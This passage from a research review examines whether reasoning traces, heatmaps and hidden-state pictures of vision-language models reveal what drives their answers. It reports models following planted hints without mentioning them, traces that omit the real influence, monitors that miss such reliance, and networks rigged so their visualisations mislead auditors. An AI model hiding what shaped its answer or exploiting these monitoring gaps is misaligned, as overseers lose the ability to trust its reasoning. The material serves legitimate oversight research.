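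Two monitors then read the traces. The *hint monitor* was given the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The *modality monitor* wasn't told about the hint and judged whether the model had based its answer on the image. The second task is closer to ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance what might have misled the model.

For the instruction-tuned models, the hint monitor did worse because their traces seldom mentioned the hint. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B received the bribery hint, which pointed to 90°. It calculated an angle of 55°, found that this was not among the options, and answered 90°. The hint monitor classified the model as having ignored the hint. The modality monitor detected that the answer didn't follow from the reasoning and classified it as not produced by the image.

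That verdict happened to be useful, but the trace would look the same if the model had guessed. The modality monitor had detected that the working did not fully account for the answer, but found no sign of what else had produced it.

The reasoning-trained models showed the opposite pattern. In another example, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly worked out a length of 2√3 from the diagram, checked it, and then gave the professor's answer of 6. The hint monitor detected this, but the modality monitor classified the answer as visually grounded because most of the trace was about the diagram. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that long, fluent traces can hide a model's overreliance on text.

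This example only weakly supports that conclusion, because the model wrote that it was giving the professor's answer. It also claimed that the user had told it to follow the professor, although the hint contains no such instruction. The monitor had instructions to reject answers that contradict what the model found in the image. An attentive person would probably have caught the switch, so the monitor was more at fault than the trace. A weaker monitor, InternVL3-38B, was worse at judging reliance on the image. GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as the original monitor in a small follow-up with one hint and two models.

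Moving the hint into the image usually made little difference to its influence or to how well monitors detected it. The exception was the debugging message, which had no measurable effect as text but changed answers when it appeared in the image. Balasubramanian and colleagues had found that models mention a written suggestion less often when it is in the image. The studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest that how noticeable a cue is may matter more than whether it is text or image.

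### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model can also settle on an answer without any hint and then write reasons for it. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues looked for this in 18 vision-language models, 12 instruction-tuned and six reasoning-trained. They cut each trace off after every step, added "Answer:" and recorded the probability of each option. Traces that ended in a right answer usually diverged from those that ended in a wrong one within the first few steps. Later steps mostly raised the probability of the option that was already most likely.

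The researchers also let models write as many steps as they liked and recorded when the preferred option stopped changing. When the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B was right, it settled on its answer at a median of step 0, before it had written anything. For the reasoning-trained version, the median was step 6. When they were wrong, the median for both was step 1, so the reasoning-trained version tended to settle on wrong answers sooner than on right ones.

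One problem shows two straight lines crossing, with an angle of 50° marked, and asks for the opposite angle, which is also 50°. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking favoured 50° before writing anything, but favoured 130° after a first step that only restated the problem. It then wrote that the two angles were next to each other and must add up to 180°, and answered 130°. A reader with the diagram can see that the angles are not next to each other, but the model had favoured 130° before it wrote this false claim, so the claim may not have been what led it to that answer.

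An early preference doesn't make the rest of the trace useless, because the model may still change its mind. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 436 MathVerse problems with full text:

| First answer | Answer after the trace | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 242 | 122 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 96 | 185 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 68 | 124 |

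The researchers summarize such results as *net gain*, the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects minus the share of right first answers that it changes to wrong ones. Net gain is 0.48 for the instruction-tuned version (96/164 − 30/272) and 0.56 for the reasoning-trained version (185/309 − 5/127).

The reasoning-trained model had first favoured a wrong option on 60% of the problems it eventually got right, so something about writing the trace must have changed those answers. That doesn't mean it reasons better than the instruction-tuned version, which got more problems right in the end (78% against 70%). The reasoning-trained model's first answers were right only 29% of the time, close to guessing among four options, so it seems to depend more on its trace partly because it can do less without one.

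When the problem appeared only in the image, the net gain fell to 0.21 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.35 for the reasoning-trained one. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues say the gains of instruction-tuned models are largest in this setting. For this model, that is true of the number of extra right answers but not of the net gain.

### What the hidden states add

The probability of an answer after a cut shows what the model would say if it had to stop there. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, instead examined the hidden states of nine open models as they answered text questions. They used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if it came from the top layer. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and at every step compared this with whether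 the answer had appeared in the text.

The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, but agreement varied widely by task. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a logic test and 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning test. Of about 168,000 detected mismatches, 58.0% were what the researchers call *confabulated steps*, in which the text continues but the internal signal hardly changes.

Li, Yang and colleagues also intervened on these steps, which is more informative than the timing alone. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy, while replacing other steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at one of these steps made answers 7.8 points more accurate than cutting it at a random step. This gain may partly reflect position, because a later cut leaves more of the useful reasoning in place. Still, much of the text in these steps seems to have had little effect on the final answer.

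It is less clear that the models had usually computed their answers long before writing them. The internal signal reached the answer at least two steps ahead of the text in only 1.4% of the detections, and 85% of confabulated steps occurred without this pattern. The categories overlap and a single trace can contain many confabulated steps, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But they fit poorly with the simple account that the model computes its answer first and then writes out reasoning for show.

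Reasoning training changed the kind of mismatch at the largest size tested. Confabulated steps made up 57.6% of detections for Qwen2.5-32B and 37.4% for a version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, while strong disagreements between the internal signal and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

Agreement also tended to be lower where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most, although one planning test accounts for much of this pattern. This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that models need their traces for hard problems, because a model could depend on several written steps and then reach high confidence in the answer shortly before stating it.

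### Can a trace omit the hint and still be faithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that planted-cue tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small language models, whose traces didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then tested these traces in three other ways.

Researchers replaced the whole trace with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the model had been using the trace even though it didn't mention the hint. In a related test, they trained models to unlearn one step at a time. For one model, at least half of the traces contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

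They also sampled up to 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. With *n* traces that follow the hint, *c* of which mention it, this is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with *k* as a sign that the traces were merely incomplete. But this measure can never fall as *k* grows. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will mention it 89% of the time, but a person reading a single trace would still find no mention of it in 87% of cases.

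The measure stayed almost flat for two other hints, one in the question's metadata and one that marked answers with black squares. The researchers argue that occasional honesty would have produced similar growth for every hint, but if the model almost never mentions some hints, the chance of a mention stays close to zero even after 16 attempts. Their AI judge adds to the uncertainty, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it found only 31% of the real ones. When they repeated the first set of tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, the findings held.

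The third test is the most convincing. It divides the hint's influence into a direct effect and an effect through the trace. Let *x* be the original question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, and *c* and *c*ₕ the traces they produce. With *p* for the probability of the hinted answer,

$$\text{direct effect} = E[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)]$$

$$\text{effect through the trace} = E[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)]$$

Suppose *p* is 10% for the original question and trace. If adding the hint while keeping the old trace raises *p* to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If combining the original question with the new trace raises *p* from 10% to 50%, the effect through the trace is 40 points. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an effect through the trace for every small model and dataset, even though the traces didn't mention the professor.

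They are therefore right that leaving out a hint doesn't make a trace post hoc, because the answer can still depend on the trace. But the same result shows why the omission matters. If a hint leads a model to write an argument for B, and the argument leads it to answer B, the trace includes the argument but leaves out what prompted it. A reader might find the argument's mistake but would be misled about why the model favoured B. Such a trace fails Barez and colleagues' completeness condition for an explanation, though it could still be worth monitoring for Korbak and colleagues' purposes.

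### Visibility, faithfulness, monitorability and localizability

Li, Ma and colleagues separate four claims that people often confuse. *Visibility* means that an observer has access to the trace. *Mechanistic faithfulness* means that the trace is faithful to the model's computation. *Behavioural monitorability* means that a monitor detects a behaviour better than a simple baseline does. *Mechanistic localizability* means that researchers can find a small part of the model that controls the behaviour. They use two case studies to test whether evidence for one claim can count as evidence for another.

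In the first, DeepSeek-14B analysed code for security flaws. The researchers could tell from its hidden states whether its trace identified a flaw, but a classifier that read only the text did about as well. When they removed the part of the hidden states that carried this information, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random parts (p = 0.051).

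A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses, using the code, trace, final answer and a reference answer. The jury chose the right label 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. In one case it accepted a claim that hidden null characters would make a program copy too much text, although all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Two people who judged the analyses agreed moderately with each other, but the jury agreed only slightly with either of them.

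A monitor can therefore fail even when it has all the information it needs. The study is less persuasive in showing that a monitor can fail to use a faithful trace, because the evidence that the trace was faithful is borderline. The jury was also judging whether an analysis was correct, which is closer to grading steps than to detecting a hidden influence.

In the second case study, factual questions contained planted hints. An expert's endorsement of a wrong option led DeepSeek-14B to choose that option in 112 of 398 cases. GPT-5.4 then correctly identified all 11 changed answers and all 11 controls in a balanced set. This perfect score doesn't show whether the trace was useful, because GPT-5.4 also had the correct answers. Every changed answer was wrong and every control was right, so it could tell them apart by checking the final answers alone.

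About 73% of the traces in the selected set mentioned the expert, but a mention doesn't show how the expert's opinion affected the computation. To find out, Li, Ma and colleagues copied hidden-state values from runs without the hint into runs with it, looking for a place where this would restore the correct answer. In seven such tests, they found no place where copying reliably restored the correct answer more in the changed cases than in the controls. The influence may be spread across the network, or these methods may have missed it.

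The researchers propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should list the links the claim depends on, from model to trace to answer to monitor, and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. For their own second study, they mark the link from model to trace as unsupported and the link from trace to answer as assumed.

### Traces that contain pictures

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published planted-cue study of traces that contain generated images. Balasubramanian and colleagues and Sánchez Villegas and colleagues put cues or whole problems into the input image, but they examined text traces. Experiments that replace crops test whether the answer depends on a picture, not whether the picture reveals an outside influence.

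A researcher could run such a test with the maze problem by adding a note that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model then drew a route through a wall to reach D, a person could see that the route was wrong, but not that the note was the reason. There is no obvious way to show that with an arrow, so the model would have to say it in words. The model might also draw the correct route to A and then answer D, much as Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking worked out the right length and then gave the professor's answer instead.

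## Heatmaps and other pictures made from a model's internals

The pictures discussed so far are part of the reasoning trace, so the model might use them. Researchers also make pictures after a model has answered, by turning numbers from inside it into an image. The answer can't depend on such a picture, but the picture might still describe the computation correctly, much as an X-ray can show a broken leg.

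### How heatmaps work

A heatmap colours each part of an input image according to how much it supposedly mattered. The simplest kind, gradient saliency, measures how much the model's score for an answer would change if one pixel changed slightly. With *x* for the image and *S* for the score of the answer, the map is

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

If making a pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the score for "dog" by 0.02, the pixel's gradient is 2. The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. When the score is already near its maximum, the gradient can be close to zero even for pixels the score depends on. Integrated Gradients is meant to fix this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

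Class activation mapping works on a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier holds a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each grid *A*ᵏ a weight and adds the grids together:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

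The weight α is the average gradient over the grid's *Z* cells. Suppose a grid that responds to floppy ears has a weight of 0.8 and one that responds to grass has −0.3. A cell with values of 1 for ears and 0.5 for grass scores 0.65 and lights up. A cell with only grass has a negative score, so it stays dark.

Attention maps are the usual choice for vision-language models. They show how much attention weight each patch of the image receives as the model writes a word. Each layer has several attention heads that compute their own weights, so there are many maps to choose from. LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 heads, and people often average over them. A weight measures how much one head drew on a patch, but later layers may make little use of that information.

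### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps by replacing the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and making new maps at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that explains why the trained network recognised a bird should lose its structure as the weights are replaced.

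Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but two popular variants, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed. Their maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no model or training. A person would usually expect a classifier to use the edges of a bird, so such a map is convincing whatever the classifier does.

In the Integrated Gradients map, the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but the outline of the bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks. The method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the blank baseline, so the shape of the image shows through, and a person looking at the map would see the bird and miss the change in values.

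In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions how much these tests prove, arguing that the result depends on the task. When an image contains two objects and only one determines the label, Guided Backpropagation highlights the right one, and its maps differ from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph of one bird, the bird is the right place to highlight anyway, so the trained network's map may differ little from a random network's.

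Whether a map fails the randomisation test can also depend on how researchers compare it with the original. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a map whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.963 after full randomisation, which looks like a clear failure, but the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce.

Passing these checks is weak evidence, because a program that turned a model's weights into coloured static would pass them perfectly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

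### What attribution cannot settle

Heatmaps belong to the family of feature attribution methods, which give each part of the input a number. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on methods with two properties that people often count as advantages. A method is *complete* if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a chosen baseline, such as a black image. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the number it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two widely used methods, have both properties.

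Suppose two models each take a single pixel as input, and both give a score of 0.5 when the pixel is black and 0.8 at its actual brightness. At that brightness, one model's score is still rising, while the other's has passed its peak and is falling. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in both, so we can't tell from it whether making the pixel brighter would raise or lower the score.

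The theorem extends this to any model class rich enough to include ordinary neural networks. Consider a rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Its guaranteed success rates for the two kinds satisfy

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than guessing. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every rising model, there are falling models for which it is right at most about 10% of the time. Plain gradients escape this result when the change is small enough, since they measure exactly that.

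A guarantee has to hold in the worst case, and trained networks might be easier, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real ones. On tables of data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing, and simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The image test may be harsher than ordinary use, because it changed one pixel at a time, while people normally use a heatmap to find regions.

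*The Attribution Impossibility*, a machine-checked proof from 2026, shows that when features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels nearly always are, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then running it many times on altered inputs. The experiments that replaced crops used the same approach.

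### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation produces a picture for a single unit in a network rather than for a single input. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the unit's activation is as high as possible. If feathers appear, researchers may conclude that the unit detects feathers.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this conclusion is wrong. They added a small classifier, *E*, which outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for the artificial ones that arise during visualisation. Let *F* be the activation of a feather unit, *D* that of a donut unit and *k* a large number. The new unit computes

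$$A = \max(0,\ D - kE) + \max(0,\ F - k(1-E))$$

The first term is zero for a photograph, so the unit responds to feathers, while the second term is zero during visualisation, so the program draws a donut. The researchers could also make units display the Mona Lisa. Replacing all the visualisations in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture with no loss of accuracy.

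This happens only if someone sabotages the network, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary one. They compared how it processed a visualisation of a class, a photograph of that class and photographs of other classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the network processed the visualisation about as differently from photographs of its own class as it did photographs of unrelated things. The similarity rose only towards the end. The artificial image seems to activate the unit by a different route from real images.

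They also proved that knowing the inputs that activate a unit most and least doesn't determine how it responds to anything in between, unless one already knows a lot about the unit. They still recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network and suggesting hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They advise against relying on it to audit a network somebody else trained.

### Attention maps in vision-language models

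The pattern in an attention map is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, measured how concentrated attention was in three small models and found a correlation of 0.001 with correct answers. The models did use the patches they attended to, since covering the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that models often attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly.

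Some attention has no obvious connection to the question. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports that four recent models gave a disproportionate share of their attention to the patches along the image's border.

A falsely reassuring heatmap could be especially harmful in medicine. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked vision-language models about chest X-rays and covered the image one patch at a time to measure how much each patch affected the model's preference for its answer. The correlation between attention and this effect ranged from −0.05 to −0.17 for three versions of Google's MedGemma and was −0.12 for Qwen3-VL. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation (0.14), but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was almost no effect for its attention to match. On a second set of X-rays, the correlations for MedGemma were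 slightly positive. Together, these results suggest that attention was nearly unrelated to what affected the answer.

Sadanandan and Behzadan's comparison with ordinary X-ray classifiers is less convincing. They present the two classifiers as passing where the vision-language models failed, and the classifiers' maps matched radiologists' outlines better than shuffled maps did. But for the better documented classifier, 20.9% of the heat fell inside the outlines, compared with 21.4% for the best MedGemma map. The researchers report occlusion correlations only for the vision-language models.

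Newer methods do better than raw attention. *AnswerMap* (2026) cuts an image into horizontal and vertical bands, shows each band to the model on its own and asks whether it contains the thing in question. The value of a cell is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability for its column. The researchers then covered the top eighth of each map and asked the original question again. These are the shares of correct answers that changed for Qwen3-VL-4B on two sets of questions:

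| Region covered | Questions about text in images | General questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Top of a map made by covering one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Top of a gradient-based map | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Top of an attention map, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The test shows that the answer depended on the region, but not that the map describes how the model used that region. If a question asks what a shop sign says, a map made by an unrelated program that finds signs would also pass, because covering the sign removes the only evidence for the answer.

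*WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) bases its map more directly on the model's computation. It estimates how much a word's score would fall if a given head could not attend to the image, then draws the map from the heads with the largest estimated effect. For the word "sheep" in one caption, this method selected 71 of the 1,024 heads. Actually blocking the selected heads affected the word more than blocking heads chosen by any of five other criteria.

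One team's maps for the word "a" in "a horse" already highlight the horse, which the team takes as a sign that the model is preparing the noun. An earlier method, TAM, comes with a score that would count this highlighting as an error, because it penalises maps for highlighting anything at words like "a". Telling which interpretation is right requires independent knowledge of what the model is doing.

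Attention can be a good guide to which image regions a model relies on, if the model was trained for that purpose. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a system with a component trained to find relevant regions. Covering the regions it attended to lowered accuracy on the V* benchmark by 47.3 points, compared with 6.1 points for covering random regions.

### V-LENS: drawing a hidden state

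A heatmap can only highlight parts of the input, so it can't show an idea that is present in the model's layers but appears in neither the image nor the text. For example, a model may answer "Africa" to the question "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" without ever writing "elephant". *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) introduces V-LENS, which uses a unified model's own image generator to look for such unstated ideas.

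Researchers take the hidden state of the word "animal" at some layer of a model. They then give the same model a separate prompt, "a photo of a thing", replace the hidden state of "thing" with the one they took, and generate an image. In the four main models they tested, the image showed an elephant.

Hidden states at different layers have different averages and spreads, so V-LENS first adjusts the state to suit its new position. With *h* for the state from layer ℓ and *R* for the layer where it goes in, the adjusted state is

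$$v = \mu_R + s_R\,\frac{D\,(h-\mu_\ell)}{\lVert D\,(h-\mu_\ell)\rVert}, \qquad D = \operatorname{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_\ell}\right)$$

Here μ is the average state at a layer and σ is the spread of each number in it. If a number is two spreads above average at layer ℓ, multiplying by *D* makes it two spreads above average for layer *R*. The rest of the formula sets the state's distance from the average to a typical value, *s*. All of these quantities come from unrelated passages of text, so the lens needs no training on pictures.

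To choose *R*, the researchers generated pictures of 12 common nouns from the nouns' hidden states and took the latest layer at which another model recognised the most pictures. Three AI models then judged what each picture in the experiments showed. People who checked samples of 600 pictures agreed with these judgements at least 88% of the time.

A single picture could show an elephant just because the generator tends to draw one. The controlled tests therefore used pairs of descriptions that end in the same word, such as "trunk", where one description fits an elephant and the other a tree. A pair counted as a success only if both internal states produced the right object, so a model that always drew an elephant for "trunk" would fail. BAGEL succeeded on 2 of 30 pairs, SenseNova-U1 on 4, HunyuanImage-3.0 on 6 and Show-o2 on 8. Only the HunyuanImage-3.0 and Show-o2 results are clearly above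 chance.

Words with two meanings were much easier. In a sentence about a whiskered seal and a red wax seal, for example, both occurrences of "seal" had to produce the right picture. BAGEL managed this for 12.5 of 20 words, averaged over two word orders, and the other three models for 15. These words already name the object, so the model only has to choose between meanings.

In another test, the models answered questions like the one about the elephant. Braun and colleagues compared V-LENS with three methods, including the logit lens, that turn a hidden state into words. A text method succeeded if the object's name was among its ten most likely words.

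| Model | Picture, at the end of the description | Best text method, same place | Picture, best later token | Best text method, best later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 10 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Show-o2 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Pictures did far better than the text methods at the last word of the description. After that word, neither approach was consistently ahead, and in HunyuanImage-3.0 the text methods found objects that the pictures missed. Success rates were also lower on a fresh set of similar questions, where V-LENS recovered the object in 33% of cases on average over three models, even though success at any of several layers counted.

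### What the generator adds

A generator draws something no matter what the hidden state contains. Given a request with the bare word in it and no hidden state from the question, it still drew the intended object 16% of the time on one set of questions and 3% of the time on the fresh set. Most of the 33% therefore comes from the hidden state.

The generator may also finish the reasoning. A state that means only "biggest land animal" could lead it to draw an elephant, as a request in those words would, even if the model had not yet identified the animal. In BAGEL, the state goes in at layer 8 of 28, so most of the network can still process it. The logit lens skips that processing, which may be part of why it finds so few elephants. This objection is weaker for Show-o2, where the state goes in at the last layer.

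Details are even less certain, because a picture of an elephant has to include a colour, a pose and a background. Braun and colleagues tested colour with texts such as "The car was painted bright red. Later I looked at it." The state of "it" alone never produced the right object with the right colour for both versions of a text. When they inserted the states of "red" and "it" together, Show-o2 succeeded on 5 of 8 new pairs and BAGEL on none of 7. A red car in such a picture comes from two states that the researchers chose to combine. If a car drawn from one state is red, the generator probably added the colour.

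Braun and colleagues do not claim to read numbers, relations or abstract ideas this way. They also warn that a model may represent an idea even when this method produces no picture of it, and their work on pronouns shows why.

### Training the picture to be right

In "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", the word "it" refers to the sandwich. Changing "ate" to "lit" makes "it" refer to the candle. On pairs of texts like these, BAGEL named the right object 78% of the time, but its internal state at the word "it" produced the right pictures for only 2% of pairs.

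*Lens tuning* trains the model to close this gap. The researchers insert the state of "it" into the drawing request and measure how poorly it guides the generator towards a picture of the sandwich. They then adjust small components added to the earlier layers to reduce that error, leaving the generator unchanged. On new texts, the share of correct pictures rose from 2% to 86% in BAGEL, from 11% to 94% in SenseNova-U1 and from 6% to 86% in HunyuanImage-3.0.

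Other kinds of training show how loosely the pictures and the answers are connected:

| Training | BAGEL: correct pictures | BAGEL: object named correctly | SenseNova-U1: correct pictures | SenseNova-U1: object named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 78% | 11% | 83% |
| Naming the object in text | 2% | 97% | 16% | 97% |
| Lens tuning | 86% | 74% | 94% | 92% |
| Making the state of "it" resemble the noun's | 68% | 54% | 85% | 5% |
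| Lens tuning with wrong pictures | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |

Pictures count as correct only if both texts in a pair succeed, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Training on text made the answers nearly perfect but barely changed the pictures. Lens tuning greatly improved BAGEL's pictures but made its answers slightly worse. In the fourth row, SenseNova-U1 drew the right objects for 85% of pairs but could almost never name them, so anyone judging its understanding by the pictures would have been badly misled.

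The pictures and answers are at least partly linked, since training on wrong pictures damaged both. Braun and colleagues looked for a closer link using short stories in which an object does or doesn't change. For example, white bread goes into a toaster or stays in its bag, and the model has to say whether it is now white or brown. Training Show-o2 on pictures of the right outcome raised its correct answers on the 80 training stories from 29 to between 33 and 48, depending on the training run. Training it on pictures of the wrong outcome lowered the number of correct pictures from 42 to between 20 and 23, but lowered the number of correct answers by only one or two. In HunyuanImage-3.0, answers improved on average whether the training pictures showed the right or the wrong outcome.

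In a second set of 56 stories, they then took the trained Show-o2's hidden states for the main object, such as the bread, and put them into the original model at every layer. The original model's correct answers rose from 41 to between 47 and 49, so the trained states carry part of the improvement into the answer.

It is less clear whether the pictures show what the hidden states carry. A hidden state holds much more than one picture shows, and the transfer moved the whole state. When the researchers replaced only the state entering the last layer, where V-LENS inserts a state for drawing in Show-o2, the model got 40 stories right, one fewer than with no transfer. The useful changes must have acted through earlier layers.

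Before lens tuning, a correct picture is a measurement that nobody arranged in advance, but tuning then rewards the model for producing correct pictures. The lens stays the same while the model changes, as if someone had warmed a thermometer's bulb by hand. The reading is accurate for the bulb but is no longer a good guide to the room's temperature. For a similar reason, Sheffield and colleagues' rule for readable points excludes pictures if later training sends error signals back through them.

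A picture that a model was trained to produce can still be informative if another test confirms it. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rewards a model for heatmaps that line up with chosen regions, which raises the same doubt. Its researchers then added noise to the images. Noise in the foreground hurt the trained model more than the original one, and noise in the background hurt it less, so training had changed what the model relied on, as well as its heatmaps. For V-LENS, a comparable test would transfer states from a Show-o2 trained on wrong pictures. If those states improved the answers just as much, the improvement would depend little on what the pictures show. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this control.

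## Studies of people reading the steps

Researchers have to test people to find out whether readable steps help them catch wrong answers, because tests on models can't show this. The researchers need to give people a mixture of right and wrong answers, vary what comes with the answers, and record which ones people accept.

### Two rates instead of one

A reader can fail in two ways, by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. Overall accuracy combines the two, and when most answers are right it says little about the first. Take a hypothetical system that gets 90 out of 100 questions right. One group of readers receives its reasoning as plain text and another receives it as an attractive diagram:

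| Hypothetical example | Plain text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Wrong answers caught | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct judgements in total | 80 | 89 |

The diagram appears to help, although its readers accepted nine of the ten wrong answers. Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would score 90. If the system were right only half the time and readers behaved the same way, the text group would still judge 80% of the answers correctly, but the diagram group only about 54%.

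With *p* for the share of answers that are right, *A* for the share of right answers that readers accept and *C* for the share of wrong answers they catch,

$$\text{overall accuracy} = pA + (1-p)\,C$$

The value of *p* depends on the system or on which questions the experimenter picked, not on the format, so studies should report *A* and *C* separately. When a single number is convenient, *A* + *C* − 1 is better than overall accuracy. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for anyone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often. In the example, it is 0.6 for the text and about 0.08 for the diagram.

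### Errors planted in moral reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often people notice faulty reasoning about a photograph. Each of 800 participants saw one photograph, a short description of a social situation, an AI model's written reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted one of three errors in the rest:

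- **Omission:** they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- **Contradiction:** they reversed a claim so that it conflicted with the rest of the reasoning.
- **Hallucination:** they added a plausible detail that was in neither the photograph nor the description.

Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system. The verdict matched the label in the source dataset half the time, and the middle columns show the two cases separately.

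| Reasoning | Reported an error | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The first row shows the false alarms. Participants answered only yes or no, so some who reported an error in flawed reasoning may have objected to something other than the planted error.

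About six in ten people missed the omissions. Unlike a contradiction or an invented detail, a missing premise leaves nothing on the page for a reader to find. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, and it seems harsh to call those readers careless. But omissions were also the most common type of error the researchers found in unedited reasoning from six vision-language models. Any check that relies on readers noticing omissions is therefore weak at catching the errors that traces most often have.

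Participants seem to have been more lenient towards verdicts they found acceptable, but not clearly worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. This complicates the idea that people stop checking once they like the conclusion. As the middle columns show, participants reported more errors in both flawed and sound reasoning when the verdict went against the label. Subtracting the false alarms gives 51 points for contradictions when the verdict matched the label and 55 when it didn't. For omissions, the figures are 27 and 21. The leniency still matters in practice, because participants missed 69% of the omissions behind verdicts that matched the label.

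Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who didn't rated it at 3.12, close to the 3.23 for intact reasoning. Finding an error may have lowered people's trust, or distrust may have made them look harder. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Park and colleagues don't claim that agreement made people less attentive.

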